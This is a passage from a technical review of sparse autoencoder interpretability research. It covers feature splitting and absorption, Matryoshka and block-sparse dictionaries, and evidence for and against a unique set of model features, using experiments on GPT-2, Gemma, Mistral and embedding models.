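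The simulation assumes that the loss keeps falling at the same rate up to 97 million latents. This is a large extrapolation, because Michaud and colleagues measured β ≈ 0.05 on synthetic spheres with between 100 and 10,000 latents. A real loss would also have to level off eventually, because at least one latent has to be active whenever the feature is present, and that activation adds to the sparsity penalty. If the loss stopped falling at 10,000 latents, the manifold would take up only 0.01% of this dictionary, and it would take thousands of such manifolds to fill half of it.

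### Which regime are real SAEs in?

Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate α in two ways. They first measured how quickly firing frequency falls with rank among the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They conclude that α would be about 0.5–0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

This conclusion seems to be a mistake. In their model, the slope is −(1 + α), so these measurements would make α negative, between about −0.4 and −0.3. Frequencies that fall this slowly would put the SAEs in the regime where the number of features discovered keeps up with width. But the measurement is weak evidence for that too, because splitting flattens the curve. If an SAE divides a common feature among 100 latents, each fires less often than the feature does.

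Their second estimate, which they call highly speculative, comes from how quickly a language model's own loss falls as the model gets larger. If larger models improve by learning rarer features, the exponent of this scaling curve should equal α. Published values of the exponent are 0.07 and 0.34.

The table shows how much difference these values would make if β is 0.05.

| α | Source | Growth in features found when width grows tenfold |
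|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Language model scaling | 9.6 times |
| 0.34 | Language model scaling | 6.1 times |
| 0.5 | Reported estimate from latents | 5.0 times |
| 0.7 | Reported estimate from latents | 4.1 times |

All four are in the crowded regime, but at α = 0.07 the crowding would be hard to notice.

The value of β is just as uncertain. The estimate of 0.05 applies only to spheres of fixed radius, and the leveling off that Michaud and colleagues saw when strength varied would nearly eliminate the crowding. They also don't know how SAEs would treat an intrinsically one-dimensional curve that ripples through many other dimensions. They leave open which regime real SAEs are in because they don't know the true frequencies of features or the typical shapes of manifolds.

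Better measurements of an SAE's total loss wouldn't answer the question. In this model, the loss falls as N^(−α) in one regime and N^(−β) in the other, so we can measure only the smaller exponent from the loss curve.

The frequency of the rarest concepts an SAE finds also can't show on its own whether near-duplicates crowd out rare concepts. According to the model, this frequency should fall as N^(−(1+α)) without crowding and N^(−(1+β)) with it. Templeton and colleagues found a threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet of about one occurrence in N tokens for N live latents. This matches an exponent of −1, which suggests that α or β is close to zero. If α is close to zero, an SAE finds new features almost as fast as it gains latents, but if β is close to zero and α is much larger, most of the additional latents go to features that the SAE has already found.

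## Can a different dictionary design stop the splitting?

Regrouping latents after training is a workaround, so researchers have also tried to change what the SAE learns. No single change is likely to stop all splitting, because nested concepts and manifolds cause it in different ways. The best-known design for nested concepts changes the training loss so that general latents keep firing. Newer designs for manifolds replace single directions with small subspaces, so one unit can represent a whole circle or surface.

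### Nested dictionaries

Absorption lets an ordinary SAE silence a general latent without losing accuracy, because its loss measures only the reconstruction from the whole dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, remove this option with a design named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several prefixes of increasing length. For Gemma 2 2B, these were the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. Each prefix must reconstruct the activation without help from later latents, and the loss adds up the errors:

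loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from prefix i. If the SAE has an L1 penalty, each prefix also pays for its own active latents.

Suppose again that "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has (0, 1), with λ = 0.1. The first prefix contains only the S latent, and the second adds the latent for "short". On the word "short", whose activation is (1, 1), the two solutions compare as follows.

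| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the first prefix | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error of the second prefix | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalties of both prefixes | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Total loss | 1.30 | 2.14 |

Absorption still reduces the penalty, but it leaves the first prefix with no active latent and so doubles that prefix's error.

Early latents contribute to every prefix and late ones only to the largest, so the early latents tend to represent common, general concepts. In a small model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female names still fired on that name, whereas the one in an ordinary SAE did not.

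On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had a first-letter absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%, and with five prefixes it took about 50% longer to train.

The benefit doesn't appear everywhere. Dalili and Mahdavi trained Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents, 120 of them active. On 35.0% of the words they tested, the latents for the first letter didn't activate at all and another latent activated in their place, compared with 21.4% for BatchTopK. The two tests differ in model, width and number of active latents, so it isn't clear what reversed the result.

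### What narrow prefixes get wrong

A short prefix is in effect a very narrow SAE. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features, because reconstructing two features badly can give a smaller error than reconstructing one perfectly.

Suppose the first prefix has a single latent, which always activates at the best strength, and we tilt its direction by an angle θ from the parent feature toward the child. When the parent occurs alone, the squared error is sin²θ. When both occur, it is 1 − sin 2θ. If the child accompanies the parent a fifth of the time, the average is

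0.8 sin²θ + 0.2(1 − sin 2θ)

This is 0.20 for the parent's exact direction but only 0.15 when the latent tilts about 13 degrees toward the child's, which gives the child's direction about a quarter of the parent's weight. Chanin and colleagues found roughly this ratio when they trained such an SAE. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help. The child never occurs without its parent, so the tilted latent fires no more often than the correct one.

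Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent latent's detecting vector and hedging adds it, so the two can cancel. Chanin and colleagues gave the shorter prefixes less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave almost perfect recovery. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each prefix 0.75 times the weight of the next longer one. The resulting SAEs beat both standard Matryoshka SAEs and ordinary SAEs on several benchmarks, including one for feature splitting. But how much of the child's direction is added or subtracted depends on how often the child accompanies the parent, so we don't expect one weight to suit every pair of features, and Chanin and colleagues found cases where it didn't.

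Matryoshka training also does little for manifolds. If the weekdays lie on a cone, an early latent can usefully represent "some day of the week", but the later latents can still each cover only part of the circle. Bhalla and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs in their tests on Llama and found manifolds spread over many latents.

### Directions that switch on together

A block-sparse dictionary treats a small group of directions, called a block, as one unit. It processes an activation in four steps:

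1. The encoder calculates several numbers for each block, one for each direction in it.
2. It computes the norm of each block's numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. It keeps the blocks with the largest norms and sets every number in the others to zero.
4. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds up the results.

The numbers inside an active block can be negative, and the dictionary doesn't limit how many are nonzero. For example, a block with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) represents Wednesday on the weekday circle as −0.22 and 0.97, and Monday as 1 and 0. Both pairs have a norm of 1, so the block is equally active on both days. If the feature is twice as strong, both numbers double and so does the norm. The norm therefore gives the feature's strength, and the ratio of the numbers gives the day.

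Fel and colleagues explain why blocks should be selected by their norm. Rotating a block's directions within their plane, and its numbers to match, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The rotation changes the individual numbers but not their norm, so a single number inside a block has no fixed meaning. To interpret a block, they find the directions in which its output varies most and plot the output along them.

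This design removes the L1 penalty's incentive to add directions between the axes of a manifold, because a block counts the same toward sparsity however many of its numbers are nonzero.

In their version, the subspace-aware SAE, Dalili and Mahdavi also penalize blocks for using dimensions they don't need. They prove that using a single block gives the lowest loss if the data contains one feature spread evenly over a sphere, a block is large enough to contain it, and the penalty is small enough. A block that handled only part of the sphere would still need all of the sphere's dimensions, so dividing the sphere between two blocks would incur the penalty for those dimensions twice. The proof doesn't cover several features at once. On synthetic data with many features, the penalty reduced the number of dimensions that blocks used for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still more than the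 one they need.

### Results on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi trained a subspace-aware SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. It had 4,096 blocks of six directions each, with 20 blocks active per token. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had the same total number of directions and 120 active latents. Besides first letters, they tested ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colors.

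| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best single-direction SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Share of the model's predictive ability preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The last row shows how well a language model can use a short description of a unit to predict when that unit fires. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a single description may not fit a block well if the block contains several related values.

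Some of the improvement comes from how the tests score blocks. Full absorption requires a letter's main latents to be exactly zero. The values in an active block almost never are, so a block is unlikely to count as fully absorbed even if it represents the letter poorly. Average absorption also counts partial failures, so it is the fairer measure for first letters. With 120 active latents, the subspace-aware SAE scored 11.3% on this measure and the best single-direction SAE scored 21.7%. With 60, BatchTopK did slightly better than the subspace-aware SAE, at 9.1% against 10.7%.

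For concept families, the test scored each block as one unit, so a block had six directions while an ordinary latent had one. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the blocks to two directions, family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best single-direction SAE's 46.4%.

The prediction test measured whether units that detect a family also identify which member is present. Each dictionary could use up to six directions, but a unit qualified only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. An SAE with one latent per weekday could identify the day perfectly, yet all seven latents would normally fail to qualify. The result shows that blocks keep a family's members together, but it doesn't show that ordinary SAEs lose the information. When each dictionary could use 24 directions, the gap narrowed to 94.8% against 86.7%.

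### Steering months and weekdays

Dalili and Mahdavi also trained a subspace-aware SAE on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with eight directions per block. They tested whether the blocks that best detected months and weekdays affect what the model writes. Each prompt gave a sentence and then repeated it, stopping before the month or weekday, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on".

One test removed everything in the block's subspace from the activation at the first "Monday". The other replaced "Monday" with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added the block's average vector for weekday names at twice its normal size. The controls used other blocks and random directions.

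| Test | Before | Chosen block | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing months | 86.1% | 40.9% | 84.7–86.1% |
| Adding months | 5.6% | 78.7% | 5.9–7.2% |
| Removing weekdays | 90.0% | 45.2% | 88.1–90.0% |
| Adding weekdays | 5.0% | 80.1% | 5.9–11.3% |

The percentages give the total probability that the next word is any month or any weekday. The large changes show that the model uses what these blocks represent. But the measure counts "Tuesday" and "Friday" alike, so it can't show that the block's circular arrangement determines which day the model chooses. The average vector is also a single direction. An ordinary latent could supply that, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

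The months don't fit neatly into one block either. Eight blocks passed a test for responding to month names, compared with 77 latents in an existing Mistral SAE. Those blocks contain 64 directions, eight in each, so the main gain is having fewer units to interpret. However, the most important block contained all twelve months in calendar order around a ring.

### Choosing a block size by description length

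Fel and colleagues built three kinds of block-sparse dictionary and tested them mainly on vision models. One has separate encoder and decoder weights. Another uses the same weights for both and keeps the directions in each block perpendicular to one another. The third switches off weak blocks by shrinking every block's norm by a fixed amount, rather than keeping a set number of blocks active.

The block size was chosen by counting the bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. Reconstruction error was not a reliable guide because larger blocks always reduce it. The bit count covers which blocks are active, the numbers inside them, the remaining error, and a share of the bits needed for the dictionary itself.

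Blocks save the most bits on the first part, which records what is active. With the sizes from the GPT-2 experiment, specifying which 20 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 179 bits, compared with about 1,089 bits for 120 of 24,576 separate latents. Larger blocks also leave a smaller error, but each active block requires more numbers, so the total number of bits eventually rises again as blocks grow.

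Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions for DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 directions per block, the blocks' outputs varied mainly in about three dimensions on average.

This is good evidence that single directions describe DINOv3's activations inefficiently. It is weaker evidence about the size of the model's own features, because the best block size fell as the dictionary got wider. An efficient description also might not match how a model works. When Anthropic's researchers tried a similar measure on SAEs for a language model in 2023, the dictionaries that people found easier to understand didn't score better.

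A more direct test used the image model Inception-v1, whose curve-detecting neurons and SAE latents each respond to a narrow range of orientations. A single block, however, responded to curves in every orientation. Its output traced a loop as the curve turned through 360 degrees, with smaller ripples that repeated two and three times per turn. Some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and its 180-degree rotation, and Fel and colleagues think these neurons respond to the ripple that repeats twice.

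### Blocks can split too

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the version with perpendicular directions under nearly ideal conditions. Their synthetic data contained 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes in a 128-dimensional space, with four of these shapes present in each activation. They used 256 blocks of three directions and kept four blocks active, so every shape could fit in a block and the number of active blocks matched the number of shapes present.

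The block that best matched each shape reproduced 77% of its variation on average, compared with 36% for a single SAE latent. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised the SAE's score to 60–65%. When some shapes tended to occur together, the blocks still scored 77%, but the grouped latents fell to 41–59%, because methods that group latents by joint firing can wrongly combine latents from different shapes that share contexts.

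Across ten block-sparse dictionaries that differed only in their random starting points, segments, spheres, helices and tori each almost always fit into a single block. Circles, disks and Swiss rolls did so in some runs but not others. Circles and disks fill only two of a block's three dimensions, but Swiss rolls fill all three, so a mismatch in dimension can't fully explain the splitting. Every shape fit into a single block in at least one run, so it was possible to recover each of them.

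When a shape split, it almost always split into two blocks. The blocks captured different directions of the same shape, at nearly right angles to each other, whereas the latents that tile a circle cover different regions of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the same shape at about the same time, became somewhat similar and then diverged. The researchers suspect that each block specialized in whatever variation the other missed, but they don't fully understand why. The split is puzzling because both blocks must fire to reconstruct the shape, and when four shapes are present, the four active blocks allow only one per shape.

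Doubling or halving the number of blocks didn't prevent splitting. Allowing more active blocks made it worse, and every shape split when eight were active. This is a serious problem for real models, where nobody knows how many features are present on each input.

Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting with a different selection rule. The rule goes through the blocks in order of their norms and skips any that overlaps too much with one already selected. Over time, one block in a competing pair tends to represent the whole shape. The rule raised the proportion of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% on the data with correlated shapes.

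They also trained ordinary block-sparse dictionaries on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Most features were split among several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

### Every design assumes a shape

Hindupur and colleagues argue that an SAE works well only when the regions in which its latents can fire match how the model arranges its concepts. Their analysis covers ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and the same reasoning applies to the newer designs.

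| Design | What it assumes about concepts | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Weak concepts that lie among strong ones |
| TopK | Concepts differ in direction and need equal numbers of latents | Concepts with many dimensions |
| Matryoshka | Concepts range from general to specific | Correlated concepts in short prefixes |
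| Block-sparse | Each concept fills a small flat subspace | Concepts larger or smaller than a block |

Hindupur and colleagues tested the assumption that every input needs the same number of latents by generating five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs used the same number of latents for every cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the larger clusters. A dictionary that keeps a fixed number of blocks per input has a similar weakness, because it assumes that every input contains the same number of features.

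Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to certain points instead of how far it extends in certain directions. The latents' strengths must add up to 1, but any number of them can be active. SpaDE perfectly separated the weak and strong clusters that ReLU SAEs had failed to separate, although it sometimes divided one cluster into several. The researchers don't consider it the best for every purpose, since it assumes that distance separates concepts.

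Tiling can be the right solution for a design based on points. Bhalla and colleagues describe such a dictionary as placing landmarks on a manifold, so that connecting nearby landmarks reproduces its overall shape. A ring of landmarks would then describe the weekday circle well, but the same ring would count as a failure in a design based on subspaces. Whether a feature has split therefore depends partly on what the researcher counts as a unit.

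A block that is too small divides a manifold, and one that is too large can combine separate features. A single block with as many dimensions as the activation would reconstruct it fully but reveal nothing about its structure. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight-line features in one three-dimensional block. In the GPT-2 dictionary, one six-dimensional block responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. This block could represent one feature for time or several separate features.

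No single block size suits every concept. In a smaller GPT-2 dictionary with 30 active numbers per token, reducing blocks from six directions to two lowered average first-letter absorption from 14.9% to 7.7% but raised family absorption from 7.9% to 19.3%. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried providing blocks of several sizes and letting training match them to features. Large blocks were selected too often because their norms were larger, and correcting for size caused small blocks to be selected too often. Features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there, even though a better assignment would have given a lower loss.

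Fel and colleagues suspect that block-sparse dictionaries don't match the structure of language models' activations, which may be hierarchical or change over the course of a text. Language models may therefore need dictionaries with a different structure. The lower absorption on GPT-2 shows that blocks can still be useful for language models, but a curve that ripples through many dimensions, like the one that represents line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would need a large block even though a single coordinate describes it.

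## Is there one true set of features to find?

We can judge a dictionary by how many of a model's true features it recovers only if the model has a definite set of them. The best evidence against such a set is that different SAEs learn different latents. These latents change with the SAE's width, can often be broken down into other latents, and depend partly on the random initialization. The main counterargument is a 2026 theory that a true set exists and SAEs differ because most are too narrow or too sparse to find all of it.

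### Moving latents between SAEs

Leask and colleagues asked whether the additional latents in a wider SAE capture information that narrower SAEs miss or represent the same information more sparsely. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and compared them by stitching, the completeness test that adds latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one. If a new latent raises the reconstruction error, it duplicates information the narrower SAE already represents, and it can replace the latents it overlaps with.

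In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask added each latent from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. To avoid testing every combination, they sorted the latents into two groups by decoder similarity. They called a latent "novel" if its cosine similarity to every latent in the narrower SAE was at most 0.7, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise.

| | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
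|---|---|---|
| Number | 657 | 879 |
| Adding the latent lowered the error | 628 | 281 |
| Adding the latent raised the error | 29 | 598 |

One novel latent fires on "make sure". The closest latent in the narrower SAE has a similarity of only 0.35 and fires on words like "suggest" and "report". Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrower SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, so the narrower SAE was incomplete.

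That doesn't count against a true set of features, because nobody would expect 768 latents to include them all. It is more worrying that the share of new latents barely fell as the SAEs got larger. Bussmann and Leask went through the seven smallest SAEs in order of size and kept only latents that weren't similar to any they already had. They kept about 44% of the latents in the first five SAEs and 40% of those in the next two.

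### Taking latents apart

A second experiment tested whether latents are indivisible. Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, called a meta-SAE, to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check whether these parts made sense, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

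The parts also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Many latents in the wide SAE therefore seem to combine what a narrower SAE represents separately, as Till had predicted.

But the parts reproduced only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions. A model that knows facts about Einstein has to distinguish him from other famous German scientists, and the missing 45% may include the information it uses to do so. The experiment shows that these latents are mixtures, but the model could still have an indivisible feature for Einstein that the SAE has combined with more general ones.

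### Different random starts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether SAEs learn a unique set of features. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP in Pythia 160M. The two were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

The researchers paired the latents one to one to maximize the average similarity of the pairs, once using the detecting vectors and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

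The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were rarely active, but some were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss concepts that another run would find.

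How much SAEs differ from one another depends on their type. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. Leask and colleagues, who used L1, found that 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same width, although they compared only decoder directions and let several latents match the same one. Yet the latents that their meta-SAE decomposed came from one of these L1 SAEs. SAEs can learn similar latents because they share a bias toward the same combinations of features, so overlap doesn't show that the latents are indivisible.

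### Can two different answers both be right?

Disagreement between SAEs is weaker evidence against one true set of features if the feature they disagree on is a manifold. Two SAEs could tile the same circle equally well, with the latents of one halfway between those of the other. Paulo and Belrose mention that SAEs with different starting weights might use different directions to represent the same nonlinear feature, but they didn't test this.

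Circles alone can't explain much of the disagreement. Suppose two SAEs each have N latents spaced evenly around the same circle, with one set rotated as far out of alignment with the other as possible. Each latent is then 180/N degrees from the nearest latent in the other SAE. Their cosine similarity is 0.90 with seven latents and 0.71 with four, so even with four, every latent still has a match above the threshold of 0.7.

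When a feature has more dimensions, two SAEs can find the same subspace but represent it with less similar latents. In three dimensions, one SAE could have latents along three perpendicular axes and their opposites, while another could use a rotated set of axes. A latent at equal angles to all three of the first SAE's axes has a cosine similarity of 0.58 to the nearest one. In eight dimensions, if each SAE had 50 latents in random directions, about 40% of the latents in one would have no match above 0.7 in the other.

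### When the sparsest dictionary is unique

Peng and colleagues assume that a true set of features exists and ask what SAEs should then find. They call these features atoms. Each atom has a single direction and a strength that is never negative. They also assume that at most K atoms are active on any input, and that among any 2K atoms, no direction is close to a weighted sum of the others.

The uniqueness theorem also requires every combination of K atoms to occur, with strengths that vary freely. Under these conditions, no other exact dictionary of the same width is as sparse, and even a wider one needs at least K active latents.

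The earlier example of colors and shapes shows why, with two atoms active per input.

1. Inputs with blue and square fill part of a flat plane, because any amount of blue can occur with any amount of square.
2. A rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of latents. Finitely many lines can't fill a plane, so one of its pairs must span exactly the same plane.
3. The same is true for blue and circle. The two planes meet only along the blue direction.
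4. The rival's two pairs must therefore share a latent that points in the blue direction.

The theorem depends heavily on feature strengths varying separately. A latent for "blue square" covers only one line in the first plane, along which blue and square occur in a fixed ratio. If they always occurred in that ratio, the inputs would lie on that line, the theorem wouldn't apply, and the combined latent would be the sparser description.

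### What a narrow SAE should find

A real SAE probably has far fewer latents than there are atoms, and its reconstruction is never exact. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. If an SAE with m latents has the correct limit on active latents and an error close to the lowest possible, it must contain every atom that is common enough compared with all the atoms beyond the m most common. A wider SAE leaves out fewer atoms, so the list of guaranteed atoms grows with width, and the earlier ones stay on it.

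Merging two common atoms into one latent causes an error whenever one occurs without the other, which happens often for common atoms. Atoms that always occur together never cause this error, so the theorem excludes them.

The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is proportional to 1/rank², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of the number of latents. If frequency falls no faster than 1/rank, the theorem guarantees nothing. The firing frequencies that Michaud and colleagues measured in Gemma Scope SAEs fall that slowly, although splitting may hide a steeper fall. Training did much better than the guarantee in one simulation with 4,096 atoms. On average, at least 93% of the latents in each narrower SAE had a counterpart with a similar firing pattern in every wider one.

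A third theorem deals with parents and children. It guarantees latents that fire on the right inputs, but it doesn't guarantee their directions. If p is the parent's direction and c the child's, with strengths s and t, then for any positive λ

sp + tc = (s + λt)p + t(c − λp)

The child latent can subtract any amount of the parent's direction if the parent latent fires more strongly to compensate, and both still fire on exactly the right inputs. So even this theory allows many equally good sets of directions for nested concepts.

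Absorption corresponds to a negative λ. Because a latent can't have a negative activation, the reconstruction is then exact only if the parent is always strong enough relative to the child. Peng and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that a child can be much stronger than its parent, but that assumption may be wrong for many concepts in language models.

They checked the proofs by computer, so any doubts concern whether the assumptions fit real models.

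### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which programs such as search engines use to compare texts. They trained TopK SAEs on the vectors of about 90 million texts, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072 latents. The narrowest SAEs could use 32 active latents per text, the middle ones 64, and the two widest 128.

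The first prediction is that many latents in a narrow SAE will persist, meaning that every wider SAE will have a latent with a similar decoder direction. The similarity threshold is again 0.7.

| Width | Wider SAEs compared | Persistent directions, Gemini | Persistent directions, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59% | 51% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 73% | 69% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48% | 39% |

About 70% of the directions at width 4,096 persisted through five increases in width, which we wouldn't expect if wider SAEs simply replaced broad latents with narrower ones. Common latents were also more likely to persist in all but the narrowest SAEs, as the theory predicts. However, any method that reduces the error on common inputs first would tend to find the same common patterns each time, whether or not those patterns are atoms.

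The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both sets of texts. Across SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on five sets of texts, 26–59% of directions matched. Almost no principal components usually matched, and the share was never above 15%. Some of the sets overlapped, so shared texts may explain part of the agreement at the upper end of the SAE range.

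The third prediction is that wide enough SAEs should have latents for both parents and children. The researchers looked for latents that matched word prefixes, places and species of organisms. For both general and specific categories, the best latent for each category was, on average, most accurate at one of the two largest widths.

Some parents also disappeared and came back. This table shows how often the Gemini latent for words starting with "a" fired on words starting with each of four longer prefixes.

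| Width | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents fired instead of the general latent on most of the words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". At a width of 131,072, those prefixes still had separate latents, but the general latent fired on nearly all the words again.

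### Molecules

Peng and colleagues explain this pattern with "molecules", which are latents whose directions combine several atoms. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every pet in the text is either a cat or a dog.

- With one latent for the family, the SAE learns mostly "pet" plus a little of both animals. This latent fires on every pet.
- With two, it learns "pet + cat" and "pet + dog". Neither fires on every pet, so the general latent has disappeared.
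- With three, it can learn the atoms, and the general latent returns.

The third latent helps only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately. If both strengths are always 1, "pet + cat" already reconstructs every cat perfectly. But if each varies independently between 0 and 1, the combined latent fails to reconstruct an eighth of the squared length on average. Separate latents remove this error, but both must be active at once. A tight limit on active latents can therefore preserve molecules such as "pet + cat" even in a wide SAE.

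This would explain why the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet cluster together. Their directions would be similar because they all contain an atom for the area. Peng and colleagues predict that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too strong to separate them.

They also wrote the direction of one latent from their 4,096-latent SAE as a sum of 17 latents from the widest SAE. The original latent responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the 17 included a separate latent for each of these meanings.

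The meta-SAE experiment broke latents from a wide SAE into parts that resembled latents from a narrow one, whereas here the narrow SAE's latent breaks into latents from the wide one. A sparse decomposition can show that two dictionaries are related, but not which one contains the atoms. Peng and colleagues use the widest SAE as a stand-in for the atoms because under their theory it should come closest to them.

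Both results may be correct for the SAEs tested. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues averaged between 35 and 44 active latents, although the widest had 128 times as many latents as the narrowest. According to the molecule account, the wide SAEs were too sparse to separate their atoms.

### How far do the tests reach?

An embedding model may be an easier case than a model that writes text. Its vector summarizes a whole passage, so topics such as food and music are likely to dominate it. A generative model's residual stream has a separate activation for each token and must also carry the information needed to predict the next token. Bricken and colleagues found their hundred kinds of "the" in a generative model. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

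A cosine similarity of 0.7 is also a loose standard for saying that two SAEs have found the same atom, since the directions can be 45 degrees apart. The "a" latent at width 2,048 passes, with a similarity of about 0.9 to the one at 131,072, although it misses most words that start with "ab", "ap" or "as". Comparing when latents fire avoids this problem. At width 4,096, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted by that measure, with a correlation threshold of 0.7, so the result doesn't depend on directions alone.

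The two sides' results on random starts agree more than their conclusions do. When Peng and colleagues retrained their Gemini SAEs from different random starts, 87% of directions matched at width 4,096 but only 54% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose also found that the shared fraction falls with width, and they concluded that SAEs diverge as they grow. But the number of matches in the Gemini SAEs rose from 3,564 to 17,856. We would expect this if each wider SAE finds more common atoms along with an even larger number of latents that depend on chance. We can't tell from these results whether those other latents would ever become consistent across random starts.

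Sparsity is the hardest part of the theory to test. The general "a" latent returned at the same time as the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128. When the researchers allowed 128 active latents at every width, the general latent no longer disappeared. This suggests that too few active latents caused the splitting, but it weakens the evidence that greater width alone brings parent latents back.

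Allowing more active latents can lower the share of persistent directions. At width 4,096, raising the number from 32 to 128 reduced that share from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement between random starts when they raised the number of active latents. The theorems assume the correct K, but nobody knows what it is for a real model. Until someone can measure it independently, a defender of the theory can blame almost any failure on the wrong choice of K.

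### Good scores from partly random SAEs

Standard evaluation scores might settle the matter if a high score meant that an SAE had found real features. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether it does by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another, they let the directions move but kept each at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the detecting vectors and trained the rest.

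These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 160 active on average.

| Version | Variation explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

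On detection, which tests how accurately automatic descriptions predict when latents fire, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the one whose decoder stayed near its random start scored 0.88. Random guessing would score 0.5.

These results are less damaging than the word "random" makes them sound. The version that came closest to the trained SAE had a fully trained encoder, which determines when each latent fires, so its latents would be expected to be easy to describe. Its decoder could also learn something, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that vector. Fully trained SAEs also usually did better than the restricted ones. Across two models and several designs, the difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30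 for editing.

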